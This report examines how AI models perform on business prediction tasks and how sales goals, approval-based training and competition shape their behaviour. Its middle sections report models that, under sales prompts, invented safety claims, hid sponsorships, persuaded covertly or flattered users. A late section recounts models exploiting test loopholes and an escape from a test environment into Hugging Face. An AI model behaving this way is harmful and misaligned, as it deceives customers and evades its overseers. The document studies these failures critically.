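A model's general knowledge is most useful to an organisation that has almost no data. *LLM4CKD* (Kabir and Munira, 2026) tested screening for early kidney disease on 284 people from rural Bangladesh, 112 of whom had the disease. It compared five language models with traditional models and with TabPFN, a general-purpose model for tables. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sick people a model flags and the share of healthy people it clears.

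With only four labelled cases, the language model Qwen-3-8B scored 0.81 and TabPFN scored 0.66. Qwen flagged 87% of the people with kidney disease, compared with 44% for TabPFN. Qwen's probabilities were also closer to the outcomes. With 32 labelled cases, TabPFN scored higher, at 0.82 to Qwen's 0.76. With no labelled cases, Qwen scored 0.78, within the 0.76 to 0.81 range of five published screening tools.

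The importance each model gave to different facts may explain why the neural network trained on local data overtook Qwen. In this population, blood in the urine was associated with 2.8 times the risk of kidney disease, and diabetes with 1.6 times. The neural network ranked blood in the urine third of nine facts and diabetes seventh. Qwen ranked diabetes first and blood in the urine sixth, as one might expect of a model relying on general medical knowledge. Such knowledge helps at first, but a model that learns from local cases can become more accurate.

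Each test group had only about 57 people. The short list of facts in the prompts came from an earlier analysis of the same dataset, so the researchers had used more than four labelled cases to prepare the test. With no examples in the prompt, Mistral-7B scored 0.79 with one prompt layout and 0.50, no better than chance, with another.

An organisation can outgrow this advantage fairly quickly. Thirty-two of these cases would include about 13 people with the disease. A lender that sees ten defaults a year would record 13 in about sixteen months, though the crossover could come earlier or later for loans than for kidney disease.

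Language models have a longer-lasting advantage with free text. The models in Yamin and colleagues' study ranked emergencies very well from written cases, where much of the answer depends on general medical knowledge. For the plumber's loan, a language model could read the letter about the stolen van and record whether the applicant lost equipment and has an insurance claim pending. The bank could then add those facts to its credit model and use old applications to test whether they help predict default.

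### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a type of product more general than a credit model but less general than a chatbot. Developers train these neural networks on a vast number of tables, mostly synthetic ones. A user then gives the model a table of past cases with their outcomes, together with the new cases, and it returns predictions without further training. The same model can serve both a bank and a hospital. Unlike a prompted chatbot, it was built to learn from the user's own past outcomes in a table, and it cannot answer a customer's email.

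*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. TabPFN-3 and a rival, TabICLv2, gave the best average results without tuning, and their lead was largest when cases were few or defaults were rare. They also did best on average at predicting how much a lender loses when a borrower defaults, which the bank needs for its cut-off. This kind of general model is therefore strong at predicting rare outcomes, but the hospital results give no reason to expect the same from a prompted chatbot.

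Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, released a newer version in September. The company's *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports first place on TabArena, a standard set of 51 prediction tasks. The new version also came first overall on a harder benchmark, but carefully tuned neural networks did better on very large tables, on groups absent from the training data and on cases from a later period. Lenders always face the last problem, because they use old loans to judge new ones. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best alternatives even on these later cases.

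*TabFM-Auto* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of these models ignore column names. They therefore cannot tell that a blood pressure of 0 means nobody took a measurement, which a chatbot would easily recognise.

### Agents that build the predictive model

A general-purpose model can also write code that fits a specialised model, and let that model make the predictions. The newest models in the evidence were tested in this role. Fu and colleagues, most of them at Google, had agents running Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash prepare the data for TabFM, Google's own tabular foundation model. The agents read the column names, fixed miscoded values, added useful formulas and tested each change on past cases. The five versions of this system took the top five places on TabArena, in a comparison that predates TabPFN-3.5. The agents' general knowledge helped, since they cut errors by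 7–8% where column names described real quantities and by 2–3% elsewhere.

The team also let a Gemini agent build any kind of model without TabFM. The agent beat tuned LightGBM, but its rating implies that it would win only about 57% of head-to-head comparisons. It ranked slightly below AutoGluon, an older program that trains and combines many models automatically. With TabFM, the same agent's rating implies that it would beat the version without TabFM about 95% of the time. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) similarly reports that, across 45 datasets, agents improved nearly every family of specialised model by suggesting changes to its design.

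An agent can also produce a predictive model that is simple enough for a person to read. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite write one rule at a time, each aimed at cases that the earlier rules had got wrong. Their program tested every rule on all the training data before accepting it. A typical set had between about 5 and 14 rules. When the language model and an established rule-learning program were given the same samples from 1,200 cases, the language model's error rate was 22.5% and the other program's was 23.4%. Replacing the column names with meaningless labels made the language model's rules less accurate, which again suggests that the gain comes from general knowledge. The advantage was much larger on text, such as spam messages and product reviews.

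The main benefit for a bank is that the finished rules can score applications without a language model, so they are as stable and easy to test as an ordinary credit model. Someone still has to choose which outcome to predict and check that the agent has not used information that would be unavailable when a customer applies.

### Which product suits which decision

When an organisation makes a decision often, has the facts in a table and has recorded the outcomes, the evidence favours a specialised model or a tabular foundation model. Most consumer lending and many hospital risk scores meet these conditions. If there are only a handful of past cases, a prompted general-purpose model is a reasonable stopgap, provided the organisation records outcomes and switches when it has enough of them. General-purpose models also suit work on letters, notes and other text, including extracting facts for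 a predictive model. For decisions such as whether a customer's complaint deserves a refund, there may be no specialised product to compare a general-purpose model with.

One model could more plausibly serve for every decision if it were an agent that built and tested a separate predictor for each one. But each predictor would still need its own data and validation.

Even the more accurate product may not lead to better decisions. All of these comparisons used past records, so they could not measure whether acting on the predictions left borrowers or patients better off. Two models with similar accuracy can also differ greatly in how evenly they treat racial groups. On the defendants' records, GPT-4o-mini with no examples was right about whether defendants would reoffend 64% of the time, and traditional models with no correction for bias were right 65% of the time. Among defendants who did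 not reoffend, the share correctly cleared differed between racial groups by 78 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and by 24 points for the traditional models.

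## How sales goals change the way AI systems behave

The accuracy tests above did not push the models towards any particular answer. A company that earns a commission on loans, supplements or flights prefers answers that lead to sales, and it can build that preference into its software. A deployer does this by writing a sales goal into the system prompt. A provider can do it less deliberately, by training a model to give answers that users like.

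### Instructions to sell

In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested what happens when a sales goal conflicts with a customer's safety. They wrote 32 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law, travel and shopping. In each, a company sold several products, and the ones with the highest profit margins could do the customer the most harm. In one, a diabetic asked about a high-sugar supplement.

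Each scenario had five levels of sales pressure in the system prompt. The baseline prompt had no sales goal. The mild version included an instruction to help customers find suitable products, the moderate version to recommend products that met sales targets, and the strong version to maximise revenue. The extreme version made revenue the only measure of success and banned "caveats that create purchase hesitation".

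Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer in conversations of several turns. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 (the tested model protected the customer) to 10 (it fully complied with the harmful instructions). Petrova and Burden counted a score of 7 or more as a catastrophic failure. They describe the failure rates below as results under extreme pressure.

| Model | Healthcare | Finance | All five areas |
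|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 18% | 17% |
| Mistral Large | 40% | 28% | 26% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 39% | 24% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 32% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24% | 38% | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 | 54% | 45% | 41% |

That label may be wrong. The average score was 1.08 at baseline and rose by 504% under extreme pressure, to about 6.5. Models that failed as rarely as the table shows could hardly average that much. The rates may instead combine all five levels, in which case failures under extreme pressure were more common than the table indicates.

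About 500 conversations scored 5 or more. In 124 of them, the model invented safety claims, such as saying a product was "clinically tested", and in 37 it steered the customer away from medical professionals. Grok 4.1 told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions.

The researchers rated each scenario for the harm that could follow, from minor to critical. No model behaved significantly better when the stakes were higher, and five behaved significantly worse. They had expected high stakes to limit bad behaviour, and the paper's title refers to that limit. The scoring could explain part of the pattern, since a judge may give the same sales talk a worse score when a life is at risk. Claude Opus 4.5 also had little room to improve, because it showed almost no bad behaviour.

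### How much the test shows

Favouritism by the judge probably doesn't explain the result, even though the judge was also the only model with no failures. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also scored 450 conversations from related scenarios, and they rated Claude models higher by about the same margin. Human scores for 100 conversations correlated with the judge's at 0.84.

Some of the worst transcripts come from the mildest levels of sales pressure. At baseline, Mistral Large had instructions to put customer safety first and no sales goal, but it still helped a 19-year-old plan a trip to Syria and invent an exchange programme to deceive their parents. Under mild pressure, Grok 4.1 wrote scripts for a health influencer to market a supplement as an "insulin alternative" to people with type 1 diabetes, who die without insulin. That prompt listed commissions of up to 50%, but the influencer also kept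 asking for help with overcoming doctors' objections. Some of the harm in these tests therefore came from models going along with the simulated customer.

The levels also overlap. One transcript is labeled "moderate," but its prompt made revenue the model's sole objective and included a statement that nobody measured customer satisfaction. In that transcript, Gemini 3 Pro recommended a cleaning product after noting in its reasoning that the product was potentially lethal.

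Few companies would openly ban safety warnings, and real customers may ask fewer leading questions than an AI instructed to find failures. Newer versions of all eight models now exist. The test is good evidence that some models would follow a reckless sales prompt and that training can prevent this, but it can't show how often customers use a model given such a prompt.

### Ordinary business language

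In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), Eric So used wording a company might plausibly write. Eight models, mostly older or smaller than those in the previous test, reviewed documents for a fictional maker of cleaning products. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator pointed out that four was still below the five that triggered a report to the board.

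Some prompts included a short paragraph that made profitability the primary objective and warned the model against both escalating routine problems and missing serious ones. Across 3,600 trials, this paragraph cut the share of reports that recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. The models also rated the problems as less severe, although the documents were identical. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 accepted the reassuring explanation about as often as before, while o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini accepted it over 15 percentage points more often.

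The paper argues that the models were not only following instructions, because no company wants its assistant to hide an accident trend, and an equally forceful instruction to prioritise safety produced no comparable shift. A follow-up with nine objectives complicates this argument. Telling four of the models to maximise profit made them accept the reassurance 8.3 points more often, but "sound business judgment" had nearly the same effect, at 7.2 points. "Reasonable diligence" added 6.1 points and a goal combining profit with safety added 6.4, both just short of statistical significance. Only the goal of safety alone had almost no effect. Perhaps almost any general business goal makes these models less cautious, even when the prompt also mentions safety.

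The documents were also deliberately ambiguous, so the experiment measures a change in judgment but can't show that the more cautious answer was right. The result is still a concern for deployers, because a harmless-looking sentence in a system prompt can change what reaches the board.

### Sponsored recommendations

A sales goal can also favour a particular seller. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged them to favour sponsoring airlines but left the choice to the model. Each customer had two flights to choose from, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

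The team found no false statements about the flights but many omissions. When a customer asked to book with a different airline and the model suggested a sponsored one, models left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and Claude Opus 4.5 left it out 98% of the time. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model that almost never recommended payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, to a customer in financial trouble. The others recommended them at least 60% of the time, although their instructions were to promote the lenders only when necessary for the user's benefit.

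Instructions to protect the customer didn't always work either. Telling GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest usually made them recommend the sponsored flight more often, in many cases over 90% of the time.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average according to one AI judge, but 65% and 71% according to two others that scored the same replies. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendation rate by at most 7 points, whereas raising the traveller's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. A request to favour sponsors was enough to bias this model's advice, even though it was not calculating the site's profit.

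The repeat also found that the two OpenAI models promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials. The team counted promotions with a keyword search, so a reply that warned against payday loans would count as promoting them. They checked 30 replies and estimated that such errors were below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish that.

Ordinary quality tests may not reveal this kind of bias. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that prompting a model to insert personalised ads lowered its scores by only about 2% on some benchmarks.

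### Whether people follow sponsored advice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models of early 2026. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

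| How the site promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Instructing the model to persuade had a large effect, while the conversation itself had little. Labels reduced the share of sponsored choices only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant. People chose sponsored books more often when the model added caveats about the other books or described them flatly, so the persuasion seems to have worked partly by making the alternatives look worse.

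When the chatbot tried to persuade participants without labels or concealment, only 22% noticed any bias. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were as willing as the others to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. After the researchers explained the trick, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points.

The books were cheap, and people might take more care over a loan. But the researchers assigned sponsorship at random, while real advertisers can choose whom to target, which might make persuasion more effective. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites two reviews of earlier experiments that found AI about as persuasive as people.

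### Advertising in ChatGPT

By 31 August 2026, less than 200 days after the ads launched, ChatGPT ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that ads do not influence the chatbot's answers. Users can avoid ads by paying for a more expensive plan or by accepting fewer free messages a day.

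The design offers some support for the promise. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that interprets the conversation and auctions that decide among advertisers. According to *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026), this system runs separately from the one that writes replies, so a slow ad doesn't delay an answer. The separation makes it harder for an advertiser to influence a reply, although outsiders can't easily check whether training has introduced a preference.

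The book experiment suggests why the separation matters. An ad beside an independent answer most resembles the chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, which had a small effect. In September, OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* that it would test a different format, in which a user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with a "Sponsored Agent" that represents the business. This agent is closer to the chatbot that was instructed to persuade. The user has chosen to talk to a seller, but the "Sponsored" labels in the experiment gave a similar warning and did little. None of these experiments tested ChatGPT's actual ads, so the size of the ads' effect is unknown.

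### Training on user approval

A provider can also make a model too agreeable without mentioning sales. After a model has learned from a large body of text and from examples of good answers, developers usually improve it with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, and a scoring system rates each one. The training program then adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely, and repeating this process many times shapes the model's habits.

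A model's behavior depends on which answers earn high ratings during training. OpenAI combines many reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers to correct ones, so rewarding what users like can make a model flatter or agree with them at the expense of good advice, a tendency called sycophancy.

Suppose the plumber asks a chatbot whether to borrow $10,000 after a bad year. A candid answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, because the plumber hoped for encouragement. A flattering answer scores 0.5 for quality and 0.95 for approval. If approval has weight *w*, the reward is

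(1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval.

When approval has a weight of 0.4, the candid answer scores higher than the flattering one, 0.74 to 0.68. At 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.725 to 0.70. The ranking switches at about 0.47, so a small change in the weights can reverse which habit the model learns. Benchmarks that give credit for lucky guesses can also distort training, but approval is closer to a sales goal because people tend to keep using a product they like.

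### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI described one such case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

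The warning signs before launch were weak. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

The rollout finished on 25 April. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

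OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when user tests look good. It also planned an optional early trial. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when bad advice soon disappoints people, but a borrower may be satisfied with a bad loan for two years before defaulting.

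OpenAI's update shows that a worse model can score higher on a test of what users like, and that a provider can give that test more weight than its own experts' doubts. It does not prove that a company knowingly sacrificed safety to increase sales, because OpenAI did not attribute the update to revenue.

There is less evidence on whether later models are better. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine leading models on advice, moral judgment and debate. Giving the models information about a user brought their responses emotionally closer to that user, but the effect on the models' independence of judgment depended on the role they were playing. Products that store information about their users may therefore need separate tests for sycophancy. The study did not compare models from before and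 after OpenAI's reforms, so it can't show whether the reforms worked.

A bank could create the same problem on a smaller scale if it trained an underwriting agent on loan officers' ratings. The agent might learn to recommend what the officers already believed. Its agreement with them would then look like accuracy, and the officers would lose a second opinion.

### Sales goals in predictive products

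Predictive products serve sales goals too, but usually through the outcome they predict or the threshold they use. Velogica, the life insurance product described earlier, predicts lapsed policies as well as deaths. A lapse has little to do with a customer's health, but it costs the insurer money, and anyone who reads the product's specification can see that lapses are part of the prediction.

Suppose the managers of the plumber's bank want to make more loans, so they raise the cut-off from 10% to 15%. An auditor can see the new cut-off and calculate that a loan at that limit has an expected loss of $500. The credit model still estimates the plumber's chance of default at 8%, because the sales goal changed only the cut-off.

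In the cleaning-products experiment, the profit goal changed the models' ratings of how serious the problems were, as well as their recommendations. *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (Cao, Jiang and Xu, 2026) reports a related effect in research that uses language models to produce measurements for a later prediction. Telling the model what the measurements were for shifted them towards that purpose. This improved results on data from before the model's knowledge cut-off but gave no advantage on later data. A bank that told a model the bank's goal and then tested it on old loans could see a similar improvement that would disappear with new applicants.

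Reading a system prompt isn't enough to find out what a sales goal does. A bank could run the same 1,000 loan applications with and without an instruction to increase lending, and compare both the risk estimates and the approvals.

Predictive products have this advantage only when someone can see the specification. If a seller keeps the predicted outcome and the threshold secret, an outsider may need years to discover that either was a bad choice.

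### Whether buyers reward candour

Buyers who lose money through bad advice have a reason to prefer candid models, which gives their providers a reason to build them. The bank loses $9,000 on each default, so it should not want an agent that rationalizes approving loans. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 almost never failed, which shows that a model can resist sales pressure and still succeed commercially, though not that customers bought these models because they resist it. OpenAI's quick reversal also suggests that a provider will act when flattery becomes obvious to many users.

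But a buyer has to notice the problem first. The fictional manufacturer would have suffered from the missed safety warnings, yet its managers would have seen only a shorter list of problems for the board. ChatGPT's test users preferred the sycophantic version, at least at first, and most people in the book experiment never noticed that the chatbot was steering them.

The incentive also fails when the software's buyer profits from the bad advice. If the bank's agent sells the plumber unnecessary payment insurance along with the loan, the bank makes money at the plumber's expense, so it might choose the more persuasive model.

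Customers can protect themselves to some extent by giving the model a clear criterion for choosing. When Maier and colleagues added a request to list the flights in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% for the open-weight models. The table may have contributed little, despite the paper's title, because asking only for the cheapest acceptable flight cut the rate to 2.4%.

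That defence works only if customers suspect bias and know what to ask for. It may also get harder to use as people delegate whole purchases to AI agents. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) describes agents that compare prices with what they have learned about a user's willingness to pay, then buy with stored payment details. Maier and colleagues doubt that comparison shopping would help the borrower in financial distress, since the harm may be done as soon as the borrower accepts the recommended loan.

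## How competition for customers affects safety testing

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o passed the company's standard tests because none of them measured sycophancy. A provider can add more tests, but each one may delay a product that rivals are trying to beat. Competition can also influence which results a provider publishes and whom it hires to check them.

### What a provider can test before a sale

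Before selling a model, a provider can measure general skills, such as programming and mathematics, and check for known dangers, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Providers usually measure skills with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On SWE-bench, for example, a model repairs faulty software and gets credit for each repair that passes automatic tests.

Tests for dangers often allow many attempts, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks grades nine AI companies, describes hacking tests of GPT-5.5 that measured whether any of 12 attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts will succeed at least once in 12 about 93% of the time (1 − 0.8¹²). The 93% figure helps in judging what a patient criminal could do,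 but a bank using the model to decide on applications needs the 20% figure, because each application gets only one decision.

Neither figure measures how well a model will work at a particular bank. Suppose a model answers 95% of a benchmark's lending questions correctly and is just as accurate on 1,000 of the bank's applications. Its 50 mistakes would cost the bank $450,000 if they were all loans to people who default, but $50,000 if they were all refusals of people who would have repaid, and the benchmark counts both kinds of mistake equally. The bank's loan officers might catch 40 of the mistakes or only five, depending on their experience and how long they spend on each file. Accuracy could also fall well below 95% if the applicants differ from the people in the benchmark.

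Before the sale, the provider knows little about the customer's cases and staff, or the consequences of the decisions involved. A benchmark can help a bank rule out weak models, but the bank still has to validate the one it chooses.

Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a provider could miss a dangerous capability before release. By contrast, a credit model that adds up points calculates scores the same way in tests and in real use.

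### Why guessing pays on most benchmarks

A loan officer who cannot judge an application from the file can say so and ask for more documents. Most benchmarks give a model no credit for doing the same. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that this scoring encourages models to present guesses as facts.

Suppose a right answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores better on average whenever *p* is above zero.

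Kalai and colleagues propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence a model should have before it answers. The average score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

Answering gains points on average only when the model's confidence *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which doesn't fit its formula.) On average, answering gains a model 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points at 80% confidence but loses it 0.2 points at 70%, so at 70% it should answer "I don't know."

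The bank's 10% cut-off is the same kind of rule, because the bank lends only when it is more than 90% sure of repayment. With *t* = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is nine times the reward for a right one, just as a default costs the bank nine times what a repaid loan earns.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each answer the same 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, one guesses and gets six right, while the other responds "I don't know."

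| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that guesses | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 4 |
| Model that abstains | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |

Under the usual scoring, the provider of the more candid model comes second and may lose customers.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They want the main benchmarks to state a penalty for wrong answers in their instructions. They argue that a separate test of honesty would have little influence as long as guessing still raises a model's scores on other tests. Ideally the penalty would reflect the real harm of a mistake, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the application and its users. A provider could therefore train a model to respect a stated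 confidence threshold, but a customer such as a bank would still have to choose the threshold, such as 90%.

It is unclear how much the benchmarks have changed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a survey from November 2025, reports that the vast majority of evaluations still used right-or-wrong scoring. But the survey appeared only two months after the paper by Kalai and colleagues, and all eight benchmarks the survey names were already on that paper's list.

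Models already differed in how readily they guessed before either paper came out. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* describes tests in which Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of questions when they were unsure. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often and gave more false answers. Both companies faced the same public benchmarks, so the scoring encourages guessing but doesn't force a provider to respond to that incentive. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described training models to be more honest about their limitations, but gave no figures on how often they now guess.

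### Publishing the best of many attempts

Providers also compete on leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, anyone can enter a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by a score based on these votes, and buyers and journalists watch the ranking closely.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some providers tested several private versions of a model and published a score only for the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

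This practice inflates scores even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose ten versions each deserve a score of 1,200, but chance in the voting adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. Some versions will be lucky. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the highest of ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, or about 1,215. Anyone who sees only that score will think the model is 15 points better than it is. The exaggeration grows with the number of versions, but more and more slowly:

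| Versions tested | Average exaggeration in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

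Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary chance, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. That is correct, but a provider that can discard the lower score benefits from such chance differences. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expected it to disappear as new votes arrived. An 11-point gain fits the calculation above if the noise is about 5 points instead of 10. Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the amount of variation in the simulation arbitrarily.

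Arena also denied favouring large companies, saying that any provider may test as many versions as the site has room for. Several members of Singh's team work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

Fresh votes correct for luck, but they don't stop a provider from tailoring a model to the voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to people. To test how much such tailoring might achieve, Singh and colleagues trained models with different proportions of Arena data. Raising the proportion from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that the test used an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result may not carry over to the leaderboard.

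As of its April 2026 update, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets providers test several unreleased versions of a model and withdraw them. Arena now marks scores from these tests as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. Providers cannot stop the testing of a public model once it has begun.

A bank can fool itself in the same way. If it tries ten system prompts on the same 1,000 old loans and keeps the most accurate one, that prompt's result will be partly due to luck. The bank should test that prompt again on loans it hasn't used yet, as developers of credit models do when they hold back cases for a final test.

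The leaderboard measures popularity, not safety, so the Arena study does not show that providers also select favourable safety results. They could, because they design many of the safety tests and decide what to publish.

### Testing time and release dates

A provider can easily calculate the sales it loses by delaying a release. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $185 million a day. If a new model would raise revenue by 5%, each week of extra testing would cost the company about $65 million in sales. The benefit of the extra testing is much harder to estimate, and part of it goes to people who aren't customers.

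In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. According to *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, The Decoder's summary of the report, testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3. People involved said the tests were less thorough and had too few resources. Sources attributed the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and xAI.

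The report also raised concerns about which model versions OpenAI had tested. OpenAI ran some tests on checkpoints, which are versions of a model still in development. It had promised to have experts give its models extra training to find out how dangerous they could become, but had done this only with older, less capable models.

OpenAI answered that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Its head of safety systems said the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well. Automated tests can do in hours what people once did in weeks, so a shorter testing period is not necessarily worse.

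Outside testers still had little time to test models before release in 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that for both GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the longest continuous access any outside tester had before release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI's outside tests finished only after GPT-5.5 was in broad use inside the company. Google made what it called very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests but before release. Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they had released the same versions they tested.

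Providers have also held models back. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed an open-weight model to allow more safety tests, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. Caution is especially sensible with open-weight models because the provider cannot recall them once people have downloaded them.

In June 2026, OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 while American officials reviewed its security risks. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared the launch in July. The government had promised a voluntary process for sharing new models, but *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* casts doubt on how voluntary it was. Earlier that month, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release.

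OpenAI's next delay was more clearly its own decision. In early August, it slowed work on a model called Astra, which it thought might have critical hacking abilities. Its safety framework required stronger safeguards first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. It cited the evidence about Astra and a July accident in which, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored.

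Competition can delay a release. AI Productivity's *Meta Delays Next Flagship AI Model After Internal Testing* cites reports that Meta postponed a model's release from March to May 2026 because the model trailed its rivals in internal tests.

The causes of the 2026 safety delays are fairly well documented. Officials were reviewing GPT-5.6, and OpenAI published its reasons for the August pause, though it may have had others. The claim that competition shortened OpenAI's tests in 2025 is plausible but depends on unnamed sources. Automation also advanced between GPT-4 and o3, which may help explain the change, and The Decoder's account does not identify any danger that the shorter tests missed.

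All of the 2026 safety delays were over cybersecurity. A break-in is visible within days and alarms governments. If a model misjudged borrowers, the defaults would appear long after its release, too late to delay it.

### When the seller pays the tester

Outside testers can make a provider's results more credible. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots among the benefits of outside testing. But a tester that depends on the provider for fees, access or permission to publish has a reason to be lenient, since it may not get the next contract if it reports a serious problem. The provider can also choose a tester known for mild conclusions.

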